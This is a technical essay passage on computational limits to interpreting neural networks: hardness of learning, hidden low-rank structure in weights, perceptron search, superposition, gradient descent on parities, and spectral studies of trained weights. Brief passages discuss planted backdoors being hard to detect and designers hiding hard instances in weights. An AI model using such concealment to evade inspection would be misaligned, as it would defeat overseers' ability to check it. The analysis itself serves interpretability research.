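Networks with two hidden layers can be hard to learn even without noise. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves, without any hardness assumption, that statistical query algorithms fail on such networks. It also shows that every polynomial-time algorithm fails if a relative of LWE, which rounds the labels instead of adding noise, cannot be solved in quasi-polynomial time. A learner that can choose the inputs can efficiently learn networks with one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues show that for some larger fixed number of layers, learning remains hard even for such a learner, assuming that LWE or a standard problem from number theory is hard.

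These constructions might depend on precisely arranged weights that would never occur by chance. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) test this in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* by adding small random noise to every weight. The noise makes networks with one hidden layer learnable in polynomial time, but learning networks with two remains hard, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator computes each output bit from a few randomly chosen bits of a secret seed, much as a random constraint involves a few variables, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random bits. With two hidden layers, the hardness therefore survives small random changes to the weights, but an adversary still chooses the weights before the noise is added.

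### A secret in plain sight

A small network can compute the parity function behind LPN. Take the secret 1011 and let s = x₁ + x₃ + x₄, the number of positions in which the secret and the input both have a 1. Three hidden neurons are enough:

output = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2).

For s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the output is 0, 1, 0 and 1, which is s mod 2. A secret with more 1s needs one neuron per 1, and the output weights keep alternating between −2 and 2.

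Someone who sees only random inputs and noisy outputs of this network has to solve LPN. With 512 input bits and a noise rate of 1/8, both of the attacks described earlier would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ samples. Someone with the weights can read the secret directly from the 512 input weights of the first hidden neuron. The weights can also reveal w in the wave networks. Their output depends only on ⟨w,x⟩, so the neurons that produce the wave can all have weights that are multiples of w.

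Results about learning from samples therefore don't show that weights are hard to read. A designer can deliberately hide something in visible weights, though nobody is trying to do this in ordinary training. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) cites work showing that detecting planted backdoors in certain models is as hard as lattice problems.

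Some questions about a network are hard in practice even when its weights are visible, and most methods for finding the part responsible for a behaviour are still heuristic, according to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026). A question is hard in the same sense as the random problems only if its answer is spread out or mixed with something else. This could happen if random initial weights cover up what training added, if the answer is an input instead of a weight, or if the network stores its features in superposition.

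### Learned structure on top of random weights

Training usually starts from random weights, so a final weight matrix is a random matrix plus the change made by training. Suppose the random part is an N × N matrix of independent entries with variance 1/N, and the change has the simplest form, θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and θ is the strength. This change multiplies the input's component along v by θ and adds that amount of u to the output.

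With N = 10,000 and θ = 2, an addition spread evenly over the matrix changes each entry by only 0.0002, compared with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the random part. But the addition can be detected from the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. This value is about 2 for the random part alone. With the addition, it is θ + 1/θ if θ exceeds 1, which gives 2.5 for θ = 2. The vectors that the matrix stretches most then have a squared correlation of 1 − 1/θ², or 0.75, with the hidden directions. If θ is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at about 2 and its vectors are unrelated to the addition. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) states this threshold for symmetric matrices, using eigenvalues, and the formulas are the same here.

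An addition below the threshold can still affect what the network does. At θ = 0.5, an input in the direction v produces an output of 0.5 along u, while the random part contributes only about 0.01 in that direction. A later layer that reads u would respond clearly to the addition, even though it isn't visible in the spectrum.

If the hidden directions are random and involve every coordinate, no method can detect the addition below the threshold, however long it runs. The matrix doesn't contain enough information, so this is not computational hardness. A statistical-computational gap appears when the addition is sparse, meaning it involves only a fraction ρ of the coordinates. This problem is sparse principal component analysis, used above as a test of the low-degree heuristic. In the symmetric version, where u and v are equal, and with θ a constant below 1, exhaustive search finds the addition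 when ρ is less than about 1/log N, but known polynomial-time methods need ρ to be at most about 1/√N.

Ding and colleagues give a family of algorithms for the range in between. Each algorithm tries every set of ℓ coordinates with every choice of signs, applies the signs to the corresponding matrix entries, and sums them. If the set lies inside the hidden support and the signs are right, the sum includes a term proportional to ℓ². The largest sum that arises by chance grows only as about ℓ^1.5, so the right sets have larger sums than any chance set once ℓ reaches about ρ²N. The running time is therefore about exp(ρ²N). The table shows this for N = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

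| Coordinates involved | Density ρ | exp(ρ²N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3 |
| 300 | 3% | 8,000 |
| 500 | 5% | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3 × 10⁴³ |

At this size, exhaustive search stops working at a density of roughly 1/ln N, or 11 per cent, so the hard range runs only from about 5 to about 11 per cent. At a constant density, *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) predicts that detection takes nearly exponential time for every θ below 1.

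The evidence that no faster algorithm exists comes from the low-degree heuristic, limits on sum-of-squares, and reductions from planted clique. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out that a bound proved by reduction is only as convincing as the claim that the starting problem is hard. That problem is planted clique in the bound for sparse principal components, and an NP-hard problem in a related bound for sparse regression.

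The difficulty of finding sparse principal components is a precedent for trained networks only if what training adds to the weights is weaker than the threshold, involves an intermediate share of the neurons, and lies on a random background that the inspector cannot remove. The last condition fails for anyone who has the initial weights, such as a developer who kept the training record, because subtracting them leaves only the addition. Other inspectors can run the network on ordinary data, and if many inputs contain the direction v, the outputs will vary more along u than along other directions. The problem stays hard when the addition is weak, moderately sparse and seldom activated by ordinary inputs, and the initial weights are lost. Only measurement can show how much of what training adds is this weak.

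### Searching for an input

Someone who can read every weight may still not know whether any input makes the network do a particular rare thing. Finding such an input would settle the question, but there are exponentially many to try.

A network built for the purpose can make the search as hard as inverting a one-way function. ReLU neurons can imitate logic gates. For example, if y₁ and y₂ are bits, ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) uses such gates to show that a polynomial-size ReLU network with constant-size weights can compute any one-way function.

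Other results concern the worst case. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-layer ReLU network with known weights can produce a given output from an input of +1s and −1s. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether the output narrows down the input to a small region is co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. The proof relies on outputs that no input produces. Whether the problem is also hard in the more practical case, where some input does produce the output, is open.

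None of this is about typical networks. The closest random problem is the binary perceptron. Take a single layer with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and m neurons whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers, and look for an input that makes every neuron's total positive. A random input makes each total positive with probability 1/2, so it succeeds with probability 2^(−m). This is a random constraint satisfaction problem in which every constraint involves all n variables. (Researchers usually describe it the other way round, with the matrix as data to memorise and the +1s and −1s as a network's weights, but the mathematics is the same.)

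The difficulty depends on m/n, the number of neurons per input. The table combines values from *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) and *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024).

| Neurons per input | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Limit of an algorithm that Kim and Roche analysed in 1998 |
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's online algorithm provably works below this |
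| 0.367 | No online algorithm works above this |
| 0.74 | Message passing appears to work up to here in simulations |
| 0.833 | Solutions cease to exist |

An online algorithm sets the inputs one at a time and never revises them. It chooses each input using the weights it has seen so far, which let it track every neuron's running total. This approach is far better than guessing. With 1,000 inputs and 300 neurons, the density is within the range where Jo and Lee's algorithm works for large n, while a random input succeeds about once in 10⁹⁰ tries.

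The success of these algorithms is surprising because at every density almost all solutions are isolated, which means they differ from every other solution in a constant fraction of the inputs. The explanation seems to be that a few solutions belong to large connected clusters and the algorithms find those. Li and Schoenbach prove part of this by showing that the probability that an online algorithm produces an isolated solution vanishes. When only the last few inputs remain, the inputs already set can be completed to at most one isolated solution, so the algorithm would have to set each remaining input correctly before seeing the weights that come after it. Survey propagation also succeeds on random 3-SAT by finding atypical solutions.

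The gap between the densities at which solutions exist and those at which known algorithms find them is much larger in a variant called the symmetric perceptron. Every neuron's total has to lie within κ√n of zero, so the task is to find an input to which the whole layer barely responds. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues, 2022) compares the limits for small κ. At κ = 0.01, solutions exist up to 0.14 neurons per input, which is about 140,000 neurons for a layer with a million inputs. Known algorithms reach a density of order κ², and stable algorithms provably fail from order κ² log₂(1/κ) because an overlap gap appears there. Ignoring constant factors, these densities correspond to about 100 and 700 neurons in the same layer.

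Vafa and Vaikuntanathan support this gap with a reduction from worst-case lattice problems, a kind of evidence that planted clique and random k-SAT lack. For an arbitrary lattice, they draw random Gaussian vectors and shift each by a lattice vector so that all of them land in the same cell. If the Gaussian is wide enough, the shifted vectors are spread almost evenly over the cell, whatever the lattice, so they can serve as the columns of a random weight matrix. An input that brings every neuron's total close to zero then gives a combination of these vectors that nearly cancels, which yields a shorter lattice vector than those already known. The proof requires the number of inputs to be a large power of the number of neurons, so it doesn't cover layers in which the two are proportional. It also doesn't cover the original perceptron, where the totals must be positive.

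The same work shows that a question about even one neuron can be hard. Given m random weights, the task is to choose their signs so that the sum is as close to zero as possible. The best choice comes within about 2^(−m) of zero. The method of Karmarkar and Karp, which repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, comes within 2^(−O(log² m)). An efficient method that came within 2^(−log^(3+ε) m), for any fixed ε > 0, would contradict a strong but standard assumption about lattices. For 1,000 weights, log₂² m is about 100, so the hard range starts below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, again ignoring constants. Networks commonly store their weights in 16 bits, and differences that small have no effect on their output.

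The perceptron is a precedent only for networks whose inputs are discrete, as text is. If the inputs can be any real numbers, finding one that makes every neuron in a layer positive is a linear programming problem, which computers solve in polynomial time. The rare output also has to depend on many unrelated conditions at once, more than about 0.74 per input judging by the simulations. If a behaviour depends on a few conditions and leaves most of the input free, an input that triggers it is easy to find, even if random inputs almost never do. Depth could make the search harder, particularly in networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because the outputs would then give no guidance about which input to try next. These results about search don't settle how hard it is to certify that no input triggers a behaviour.

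### Reading features in superposition

To read a state in superposition, an inspector has to work out which features' directions add up to it. Suppose there are 1,000,000 features with random directions, the inspector knows all the directions, and 100 features are active at a time.

An efficient method is to find the combination of features that reproduces the state exactly with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. According to a bound in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010), this recovers the active features if the state has more than about 2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 dimensions, where n is the number of features and k is the number active. In the example, with a million features, the bound is about 1,970 dimensions. By the same bound, 4,096 dimensions are enough for about 227 active features. *Living on the edge* (2013) proves that methods of this kind have a sharp transition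 between almost always failing and almost always succeeding.

A search with unlimited time needs fewer dimensions than standard efficient methods do. Suppose the active features all have strength 1 and the state contains noise with 1 per cent of the signal's variance. The formula in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression* (2019) then gives a minimum of about 400 dimensions for any method. The formula in *High-Dimensional Regression with Binary Coefficients* (2017) gives about 2,780 for standard efficient methods. *Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression. Algorithmic Barriers and a Local Search Algorithm* (2017) finds that an overlap gap appears within a constant factor of the efficient threshold, which suggests that the difficulty is real.

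Networks must be able to read their own features, which favors staying out of this hard range. A neuron in the next layer can only measure the state along one direction and apply a ReLU, which is cruder than the efficient method above. With 1,970 dimensions, the other active features disturb each measurement by about 0.22, so around 13,000 of the inactive features would give a reading above one half. A neuron that uses only a few features can tolerate occasional errors, but it cannot search exhaustively. If the features are the ones the network uses, decoding them with known directions should usually be feasible.

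An inspector normally doesn't know the directions and has to learn them from many recorded states, a problem called dictionary learning. The first algorithm with provable guarantees could not handle more directions than dimensions. The next ones could, and they worked by comparing pairs of states. The dot product of two states is near 1 or −1 if they share an active feature and near 0 if they share none. With k active features per state in d dimensions, it also has a random error of about k/√d, so the comparison works when k is well below √d. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013) used this idea in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* to learn more directions than dimensions in polynomial time. In the example, the error is about 2.3, which is too large for a shared feature to be noticeable.

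Later methods allow many more active features. *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) allows up to d divided by a power of log d, but takes quasi-polynomial time. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022) reduces the running time to polynomial when the directions are random.

1. Pick one state and give every other state a weight equal to its squared dot product with the chosen one. States that share features with it then count for more on average.
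2. Compute how the weighted states vary, and subtract the variation that all states have in common. The directions that stand out span the space of the chosen state's active features.
3. Do the same for other states. If two states share exactly one feature, their spaces meet in a line, which is that feature's direction.
4. Use these rough directions to work out which features are active in each state, and average over many states to make the directions precise.

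This proves that learning unknown directions can be easy even when many features are active, but the guarantee doesn't apply at realistic sizes. It allows about d/log⁶ d active features, which, ignoring constants, is less than one until d exceeds 24 million. One of its error terms is also small only if n·k is well below d². With a million features and 100 active, this requires more than 10,000 dimensions even without the logarithmic factors. In the hardest range, the method needs about d⁴ states, or 10¹⁶ at 10,000 dimensions. The proofs don't cover smaller networks, but that isn't evidence that the problem is hard there.

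There is evidence that a related problem is hard. If features are active independently of one another, an inspector can subtract the mean from the d-dimensional state and average the product of every three coordinates. These averages form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, which is a sum with one term per feature. Each term depends only on that feature's direction and on how its activity varies. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* (2016) shows how to recover up to about d^1.5 random directions from such an array. The array contains enough information to determine up to about d² directions, but Wein (2022) proves in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* that low-degree polynomials fail once there are substantially more than d^1.5.

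At 1,970 dimensions, the efficient limit is about 87,000 features and the array determines up to about 3.9 million, so a million features fall in the apparently hard range. This range applies only to averages of three coordinates; averages of four raise the efficient limit to about d², which is 3.9 million here. They require more data, but an inspector who can run the network can collect as much as time allows. Wein's problem is also to find a single direction that is slightly stronger than the rest, and he regards the result as evidence of hardness only when the array contains noise. Without noise, the fractional parts of the entries reveal the answer, so this is another problem that exact arithmetic can solve and statistical methods cannot.

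These results would be a precedent only if a network stored far more features than the available averages can separate, or kept so many active at once that its states became hard to tell apart. The features would also have to point in random directions and be active independently, because both the algorithms and the evidence of hardness assume this. In text, features for French and for Parisian street names would often be active together. Such correlations invalidate the guarantees, but they also give an inspector statistical clues that the random problems lack.

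## What gradient descent can and cannot find

A sampler can produce a hard random instance in one step because it doesn't have to search for anything. Gradient descent reaches a trained network's weights through many small changes, each computed from examples. It cannot find many of the functions that a network could compute, including those used in several of the hardness proofs above. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that trained networks are not typical hard instances.

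### Why gradient descent fails on parities

Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a set S of bits is their product, χ_S(x). The training examples are random strings x of n bits, labelled with χ_S(x) for a secret set S of k bits. (This is LPN without noise, and with only k 1s in the secret.) Let f(x) be the network's output. For any one weight, let h(x) be the rate at which f(x) changes as that weight changes. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for that weight is

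average of f(x)h(x) − average of χ_S(x)h(x).

1. Only the second average depends on the secret. It measures the correlation between χ_S and h.
2. Any two different parities are uncorrelated because, as noted earlier, they agree on exactly half of all strings.
3. Parities therefore behave like perpendicular directions, and the squared correlations of h with all of them add up to no more than the average of h².
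4. If there are N candidates for S and h² averages 1, the squared correlation with a typical candidate is at most about 1/N. The part of the gradient that depends on the secret is then at most about 1/√N.

For 3 secret bits out of 50, there are 19,600 candidates and the limit is 0.007. For 10 out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates and the limit is 2 × 10⁻¹². Estimating the gradient from B examples adds a random error of about 1/√B, so the secret has a detectable effect on a single weight only when B is comparable to N. Using that many examples is practical for 19,600 candidates but infeasible for 10²³. Changing the architecture doesn't help, because the argument holds for any function h.

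The same limit follows from counting statistical queries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a query with tolerance τ can test only about 1/τ² candidates. Boix-Adserà treats the gradient of each weight at each step as one query in *Average-case statistical query algorithms*. With a million weights and a tolerance of 0.01, a step tests at most 10 billion candidates, so covering all the ten-bit parities takes at least 26 trillion steps.

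A tiny gradient does not by itself prove that learning will fail. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could still reconstruct the parity from exact gradients on a list of random inputs. The theorems therefore assume that the gradients have limited precision. In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà add random noise to every update of a fully connected network, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. They bound the probability that training ever does noticeably better than a constant guess. For 10 secret bits out of 1,000, with noise a thousandth of the largest permitted step, that probability is at most about one in a thousand after a trillion steps.

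None of this makes noiseless parities a hard problem, since Gaussian elimination solves them. With noisy labels, gradient descent has much less to be ashamed of. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm learns noisy parities of k bits in time n^o(k), so the exponent grows in proportion to k for every known method. (The secret is sparse here, whereas in the noisy k-XOR problem the equations are.)

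### Experiments on small parities

Gradient descent finds the secret when k is small. The main experiments in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) used 15 combinations of architecture and settings, and parities of k = 2 to 4 bits out of n = 10 to 30, which allow at most 27,405 candidate secrets. The networks learned within 100,000 steps, and the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n that increases with k. The loss stayed at the level of random guessing for most of a run, then fell abruptly.

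The weights were moving steadily towards the solution long before the loss changed, even though the curve looks like the result of a random search and a random search would take a similar number of steps. For example, suppose 4 of 51 bits are secret and a ReLU neuron's weights all start at 1. The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, so for the weight on bit i, h(x) is xᵢ when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Multiplying h by χ_S cancels xᵢ and leaves a parity of 3 bits if bit i is in the secret set, and gives a parity of 5 bits if it isn't. The majority correlates better with small parities than with large ones, and the average gradients are about 0.0011 for the secret bits and 0.00007 for the others.

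Both figures are much smaller than the variation between examples, which is about 0.7. The secret weights start to stand out only after about 380,000 examples, which is comparable to the number of candidates, 249,900. Until then the output barely correlates with the parity, because a strong correlation requires large weights on all four bits at once. The loss therefore stays flat while the weights improve.

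The networks also learned with 49 per cent label noise. Gaussian elimination would fail on such data, so the networks were not performing a disguised version of it. Averaging many weak signals does tolerate noise, though it then needs more examples.

*Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues) describes a trade-off between data, computing time, network width and luck. A wide network searches in parallel, since each extra neuron is another chance for random initial weights to favour the secret bits. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) derives a minimum width from the statistical query limit, counting only neurons that respond differently from one another. Below this minimum, a learner that ignores gradients smaller than its precision receives only zero gradients, whichever parity is the target.

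The number of steps needed still grows with k. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of bounded size need at least about n^(k−1) steps when each step uses new data, and they have proved similar limits under specific assumptions. Ignoring constants, that is 2,500 steps for 3 bits out of 50 and 10²⁷ for 10 out of 1,000. The experiments have covered only easier cases. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which proposes a change to gradient descent meant to shorten the long delay before a network generalises, tests it on 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. The last has the most candidate sets of bits, 230,300.

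### Functions that can be learned in stages

A ten-bit parity can become easy to learn if the label also contains simpler terms. Number the ten secret bits x₁ to x₁₀ and suppose the label is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

The ten secret bits could be any of the 1,000 input bits. But x₁ correlates with the label on its own, so the first stage has only 1,000 candidates. Once the network has learned x₁, some of its neurons have a large weight on that bit, and whether they are active correlates with x₁. For the weight connecting bit j to such a neuron, h(x) then contains the product x₁xⱼ, which matches a term of the label only when j is the second secret bit. This second stage has 999 candidates, and the third has 998. All ten stages together have 9,955 candidates, compared with 2.6 × 10²³ for the parity by itself.

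Functions like this have the merged-staircase property, meaning their terms can be ordered so that each contains at most one bit that has not appeared before. Abbe and Boix-Adserà cite earlier work which found that this property nearly determines which functions of a few bits wide two-layer networks can learn from a number of examples proportional to n. They prove that the property is necessary for a much broader class of networks, as long as training treats all input positions alike.

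They also generalise the result to larger leaps. The leap of a function is the greatest number of new bits that any term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. A staircase has a leap of 1, and a lone parity of k bits has a leap of k. The function x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 3, because the network must find three bits at once before the fourth becomes easy to find. The difficulty of learning a function is thought to depend on its leap and hardly at all on the total number of bits.

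Gradient descent must also be able to make initial progress on a function. On random bits, a fully connected network with random initial weights can efficiently beat a constant guess only if the target correlates noticeably with some parity of very few bits, or of nearly all the bits. The second case is easy for the same reason as the first, since there are as many ways to leave out three bits as to choose three. More layers don't help with this initial progress, since Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that two are enough for every function that meets this condition.

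### Whether every circuit has a learning story

Some researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, find these results encouraging. They argue that if gradient descent cannot find complicated functions all at once, then each circuit (a part of the network that performs some job) must have grown out of simpler parts, each of which was easy enough to find and lowered the loss. A circuit's learning story is the sequence in which these parts were learned.

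An interpreter could use such a story to understand a circuit in stages. In the staircase example, someone who follows the stages has to make ten choices among at most 1,000 possibilities each. In a real network, the interpreter would explain an early, simple version of a circuit, then explain each change in terms of the version before it. A proposed explanation is also probably wrong if it involves a mechanism that gradient descent had no way to reach.

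The argument goes somewhat beyond what the theorems prove, because they rely on parities being uncorrelated over random bits, and natural text has no comparably tidy set of functions. Gradient descent can also find the 3 relevant bits out of 50 without simpler terms to guide it. The loss shows no progress during most of that process, so an account of learning would have to track the weights as well as the loss.

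Intermediate stages may not survive training, either. A network with little spare capacity can overwrite an old circuit once a better one has replaced it, and the final weights would then contain the result without the steps that led to it. Looking for the earlier circuits would require the training record.

A network may also have learned the simpler parts from quite different data. For example, a language model can solve a system of parity equations by recognising the problem and applying elimination, which it learned from mathematical texts and worked examples. Gradient descent on the parity examples alone would not have produced this ability at large n. To explain how the model learned it, an interpreter would have to look at the algebra textbooks in its training data, but nothing about the parity task would suggest looking there. The explanation would also be long if it involved a very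 large number of stages, even if each stage were simple.

### Easy to produce and hard to analyse

The more basic objection is that an efficient process can produce an object that no efficient process can analyse. A computer can multiply two large primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Coin tosses are enough to generate a graph with a planted clique, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the clique when its size is below √n.

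Knowing exactly how the process works doesn't change this. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value. They see complexity as the obstacle, but expect a theory to capture regularities beneath it. The sampler for planted clique is equally open to inspection and far simpler than training. The theory Simon and colleagues foresee would also mainly predict coarse statistics, which might describe a network's average behaviour well without revealing how any particular circuit works.

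The limits on gradient descent therefore restrict which functions trained networks compute, and this rules out some of the hard cases. The proofs above that learning is hard used wave networks and networks built from pseudorandom generators. Training on the inputs and outputs of these networks cannot reproduce them, because a successful run would be an efficient learning algorithm, and the proofs show that none exists if their assumptions hold.

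But a function can be easy to learn and hard to invert. Suppose each output bit depends on five input bits a, b, c, d and e, and equals a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ (d AND e), where ⊕ adds bits and keeps only whether the total is odd or even. Functions of this form, with each output's input bits chosen at random, are candidates for the local pseudorandom generators mentioned above. If we write the bits as ±1, with −1 for true, each output is abc(1 + d + e − de)/2. The leap is 3, because of the term abc, and after that d and e can be added one at a time. With 200 input bits, the first stage has about 1.3 million possible sets of three bits, which is within reach of ordinary training.

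A network trained on a function whose outputs each depend on five input bits might be perfectly readable, with large weights showing which bits each output uses. Finding an input that gives a specified list of outputs could still be intractable. Similarly, finding factors for a given product is hard even if a network's weights clearly show how it multiplies. The difficulty in both cases comes from the task, so any correct program would have it. It matters much more for finding an input that triggers a behaviour than for understanding the mechanism.

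### Whether training can hide an answer by accident

The weights themselves would be hard to read only if training acted somewhat like a one-way function. Training turns initial weights and a stream of examples into final weights, and recovering those inputs from the final weights may well be infeasible. That alone would not be a problem for an interpreter, who wants to know what the network does and has little use for its random initial weights. In planted clique, the answer itself is hard to recover. In the parity experiments, training mostly obscures the initial weights, and the secret bits end up with conspicuously large weights.

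Training can hide an answer if someone sets it up to do so. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if the network starts from specially constructed weights. These weights don't depend on the function the network will learn. The gradient on a single example depends strongly on that example's label, so a suitably arranged network can store the examples in its weights and compute with them. This lets it learn even large parities. Averaging over a large enough batch destroys the information, and the paper proves that gradient descent with large batches and some noise fails on those parities from any starting point.

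A designer could use the same construction to run a program that picks a secret, writes a hard instance into the weights and erases the secret. So if one-way functions exist, no theorem can guarantee that every network produced by gradient descent has readable weights. A guarantee would have to depend on the architecture and the initial weights.

Ordinary networks don't seem to lack the capacity for such a computation. Raz, in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proves that an algorithm with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many samples to learn parities on n input bits. For 1,000 input bits, this threshold is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, and even a small network has more memory than that. But it lacks the arrangement of memory and computing parts that Abbe and Sandon build in by hand.

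Abbe and Boix-Adserà formalize this difference in a theorem. A fully connected network with independent Gaussian initial weights starts out symmetric in its inputs and their signs. Reversing the signs of some inputs throughout the data has the same effect on training as reversing the corresponding initial weights. So if the network can learn a function, it can also learn every version of that function with some input signs reversed, and learning all of these versions may be hard.

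Their example is the sum of the inputs, each +1 or −1, reduced modulo 8. The function is simple and contains no secret. Now reverse the signs of an unknown set of inputs. Let b be the input as a string of 0s and 1s, and let t be a string with a 1 at each reversed position. With d inputs, the sum becomes

d − 2(number of 1s in b) − 2(number of 1s in t) + 4⟨b,t⟩ (mod 8).

The first two terms are known, and the third has only four possible values modulo 8, so the learner can try all four. The remaining term, 4⟨b,t⟩ modulo 8, is 0 or 4 depending on the parity of ⟨b,t⟩. The labels in the theorem also contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so choosing the nearer of these two values gives the right parity about 98 per cent of the time. Recovering t from these noisy parities is LPN with the secret t. If LPN is hard at the relevant noise rates, stochastic gradient descent on such a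 network cannot learn the sum modulo 8 from noisy labels in polynomial time, although a short program can compute it quickly.

An ordinary network is therefore unlikely to learn to imitate an arbitrary algorithm by accident, let alone one that conceals its own workings. This protection is weaker for large language models. A transformer, the usual architecture for text, treats all positions alike only if it has no information about word order, and in practice it has that information. Any network also loses its initial symmetry as it learns. Training after the main stage starts from highly structured weights, so theorems about random initial weights don't apply to it.

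An answer can also be hidden without a concealed program. Training from random weights supplies the ingredients of the sparse-addition problem described earlier. Gradient descent tends to strengthen a useful change, which makes the change easier to see, as happened with the parities. But nothing drives it to keep strengthening the change once the loss stops improving. It could therefore settle on a change like the one of strength 0.5 in the earlier example, which later layers can use although it doesn't show in the matrix's spectrum.

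## What measurements of trained networks show

Experiments can help determine whether trained networks contain structure that is too faint or too mixed to find. Researchers can compare trained weights with random ones, delete parts of a network to see what breaks, and test interpretability methods on data whose structure they already know.

### Which weights look random

A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. In a large matrix of independent random numbers, the singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which covers a fixed range. Training pushes some singular values outside that range, and those that remain inside are called the bulk.

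In image classifiers, the bulk of a weight matrix's singular values still looks random after training. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) tested networks ranging from one with three hidden layers of 512 neurons to the much larger AlexNet and VGG19. Neighbouring singular values of a random matrix repel one another, which produces a characteristic pattern of gaps, and every layer tested was consistent with that pattern. In most layers, only the directions with the largest singular values departed clearly from randomness.

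The number of singular values outside the random range depends on the layer and the task. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, found only 10 of 4,096 above the range in one layer of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In the first layer of a simpler network, 226 of 1,024 were above the range after training on the same images, but only 51 after training on handwritten digits, which are easier to classify. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, give the example of two layers of one vision transformer. The first has 99.73 per cent of its spectrum within the random range, and the second has 73 per cent and is poorly fitted by the random curve.

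In language models, too, some weight matrices look more random than others. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In these models' attention layers, query and key matrices determine which other words a word draws on, and value and attention-output matrices determine what it takes from them. The query matrices departed strongly from randomness in all three models, while the attention-output matrices stayed close to it. Directions whose singular values fell outside the range expected of a random matrix also tended to line up with the main directions in which a layer's inputs varied, while directions inside that range mostly did not. Part of what training adds is therefore easy to locate from the weights alone.

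A close fit to a random curve can be weaker evidence of randomness than it seems. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) reports 10 to 30 outliers in the table that gives GPT-2 its initial representation of each token, above a bulk that follows theory almost exactly. But the theoretical curve uses correlations estimated from the same table, so it already includes any structure in those correlations.

### Removing the random-looking part

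The directions with the largest singular values matter most to a model's performance. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, deleted the top 1 per cent of directions in selected layers of four language models. The models kept between 42 and 89 per cent of their scores on five reasoning benchmarks. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, this lowered scores more than five comparable edits in random directions did on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 18.

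But the rest of the spectrum also matters. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), Dewage, Pensky and colleagues deleted large or small singular values from attention matrices and retested the models on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both.

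| Model | Singular values deleted | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | The largest third | 81 → 26 | 63 → 27 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | A third, drawn at random from the smaller ones | 76 → 71 | 46 → 33 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | A fifth, drawn the same way, from value matrices only | 82 → 65 | 66 → 25 |

Dewage and colleagues describe the large values as signal and the small ones as a random-like bulk, but their cut-off is low. For a square matrix, it is twice the median squared singular value, and about 1,300 of the 4,096 singular values of a purely random matrix would have squares above it. They count 1,519 above it in the average query matrix of LLaMA-2-7B, so the counts are weak evidence of how much structure there is. The deletions still show that small singular values matter, because LLaMA-2 lost more than half of its margin over guessing on MMLU, and LLaMA-3 lost all of it.

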